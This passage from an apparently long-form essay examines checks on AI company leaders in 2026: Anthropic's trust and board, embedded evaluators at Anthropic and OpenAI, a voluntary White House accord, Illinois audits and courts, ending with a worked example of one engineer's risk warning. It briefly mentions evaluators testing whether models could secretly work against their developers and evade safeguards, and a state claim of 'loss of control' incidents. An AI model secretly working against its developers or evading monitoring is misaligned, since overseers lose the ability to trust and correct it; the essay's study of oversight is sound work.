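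The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board in early October, before Anthropic listed its shares. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats had been empty since May. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have broken the tie in his own favour, unless he had a conflict of interest.

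Some of Anthropic's other arrangements give its leaders closer ties to the people who oversee them. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and don't require it to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

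The trust also might not survive a serious dispute with the founders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic as explaining that only sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. According to loops, the certificate no longer let shareholders do this by October 2026. The power to dissolve the trust is, loops presumes, in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. After reading the registration document, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them.

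If he is right, a dispute at Anthropic might resemble OpenAI's in 2023. The trust would have the formal authority, but the outcome would depend on whether the staff supported the founders. The founders might still hesitate to overrule the trust, because they have told investors and the public that it protects the company's mission.

The trust receives advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would help it respond before they happen. But there appears to be no public record of the trust's directors overruling Anthropic's management.

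### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years, usually with limited access. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Evaluators working alongside staff can see how a model develops in training and hear what worries the engineers, long before a board considers a release.

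Anthropic had gone further by December. In October it began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and about as much access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

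Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. It is reviewing a chapter of a risk report from August, so its work comes too late for any decision that relied on the report. The consultancy Accenture is evaluating Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm its customers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting, and that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators.

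OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
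| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well the company monitors its models |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment |

Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

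Apollo also must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

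This falls short of employee-like access, as critics say. An employee can talk privately over lunch, which is how people often learn about problems nobody has written down. But METR chooses what to investigate within the training run it is examining, and before OpenAI releases the model, it might find a fault that the company's own tests missed.

Both companies choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants another contract may have a reason to be tactful. The published terms also let evaluators report dangers but not stop releases. Evaluators influence a leader by making her expect to explain herself in public, so she feels less pressure to think hard beforehand if their report might come out months later with passages removed.

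### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord when they explain their work with evaluators. But more than two weeks before they signed it, their chief executives had promised to embed evaluators, so the accord cannot have prompted those promises. It may have made the promises harder to abandon or easier to weaken. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

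An Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028. Unlike the accord, it does not depend on a leader's continued goodwill, but it had not changed anything inside the companies by December 2026. An annual audit would also usually come too late to stop a particular release. If a company released models evenly throughout the year and auditors examined them all at the end, the average model would have been out for about six months before its audit.

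Late audits could still improve decisions if leaders prepared for them by checking their reasons more carefully. But a leader could also prepare by learning to satisfy the auditor's checklist.

| Check | In practice by December 2026? | Information before a release? | Independent of the leader? | Power to stop a release? | Able to survive resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | Yes, mainly from company leaders | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
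| Anthropic's trust | Yes | Notice of some actions | Mostly | Only through the directors it elects | Uncertain |
| Embedded evaluators | Just begun | Often, within agreed limits | Partly, since the company chooses them | No | Unknown |
| White House accord | In part, through evaluators | Only through company arrangements | No | No | No, it is voluntary |
| Illinois audits | No, they start in 2028 | Rarely | Depends on who chooses the auditor | Unlikely | Better than a voluntary promise |

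### Legislatures and courts

Legislatures and courts can check officials as well as companies. The US Congress can question officials, demand documents and withhold money, and courts can block a president's unlawful orders. Neither can do much when an official exerts influence without making a formal decision. Trump called for Huang's return in a social media post, for example, so there was no formal decision for Congress or a court to block. In China, the party that Xi Jinping leads controls the courts and the legislature, so they are unlikely to restrain him.

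Courts are independent of company leaders, and their orders are hard to ignore. But judges decide whether someone broke the law, not whether they estimated a risk correctly, and cases usually begin after the harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

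A lawsuit can also reveal what a leader knew, because the parties have to hand over documents and testify. Sutskever described his memo under oath nearly two years after the directors read it, and only because Musk had sued. That was too late to help the 2023 board. A leader who expects her messages to appear in court may take written warnings more seriously, but she may also tell her staff to stop putting warnings in writing.

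### What could happen to one warning

Suppose a company has all of these checks, on the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks before a release, an engineer concludes that the new model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. She tells the chief executive, who had estimated 2%. Like the leader in the earlier advice example, he raises his estimate only to 4%, which is below the 5% threshold, and decides to release the model.

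The safety committee meets a week later. The executives' briefing gives the company's estimate as 4% and mentions near the end that one engineer thought the risk was higher. The briefing is accurate but leaves out her figure, 10%, and what she based it on. The committee could halt the release but sees no reason to. If she had written to the committee directly, its members could have compared the two estimates and asked for another test.

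The trustees hear nothing about the release because it is not one of the actions that require advance notice. If a friend on the staff alerted them, they would have a few days to convince the directors they had elected. With one of their seats vacant, the vote could be tied, and the chief executive would break the tie.

The engineer considers talking to the embedded evaluators, but she is not on the approved list, so they would have to inform the company before having a substantive conversation with her. The evaluators might find the fault themselves, but their report is not due for three months. She has nobody to appeal to under the accord, and the auditors will not arrive until next year. If the model causes harm, a court may eventually read her warning.

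The warning has a better chance if she is willing to pursue it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she takes it beyond the chief executive, and that she can then reach the directors through either the committee or the evaluators. If each route has an independent 25% chance of getting the release stopped, her warning succeeds about 26% of the time:

0.60 × (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.26

If she has just seen colleagues fired after talking to outsiders, the chance that she pursues it might fall to 20%, whatever the reason for the firings. Her warning would then succeed only about 9% of the time. A third route as good as the other two would raise that to just 12%, so the company would gain much more by making it safe for her to speak.

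The release will probably go well even if her estimate is right. The chief executive may then remember her warning as a false alarm, and she may find it harder to persuade him next time.
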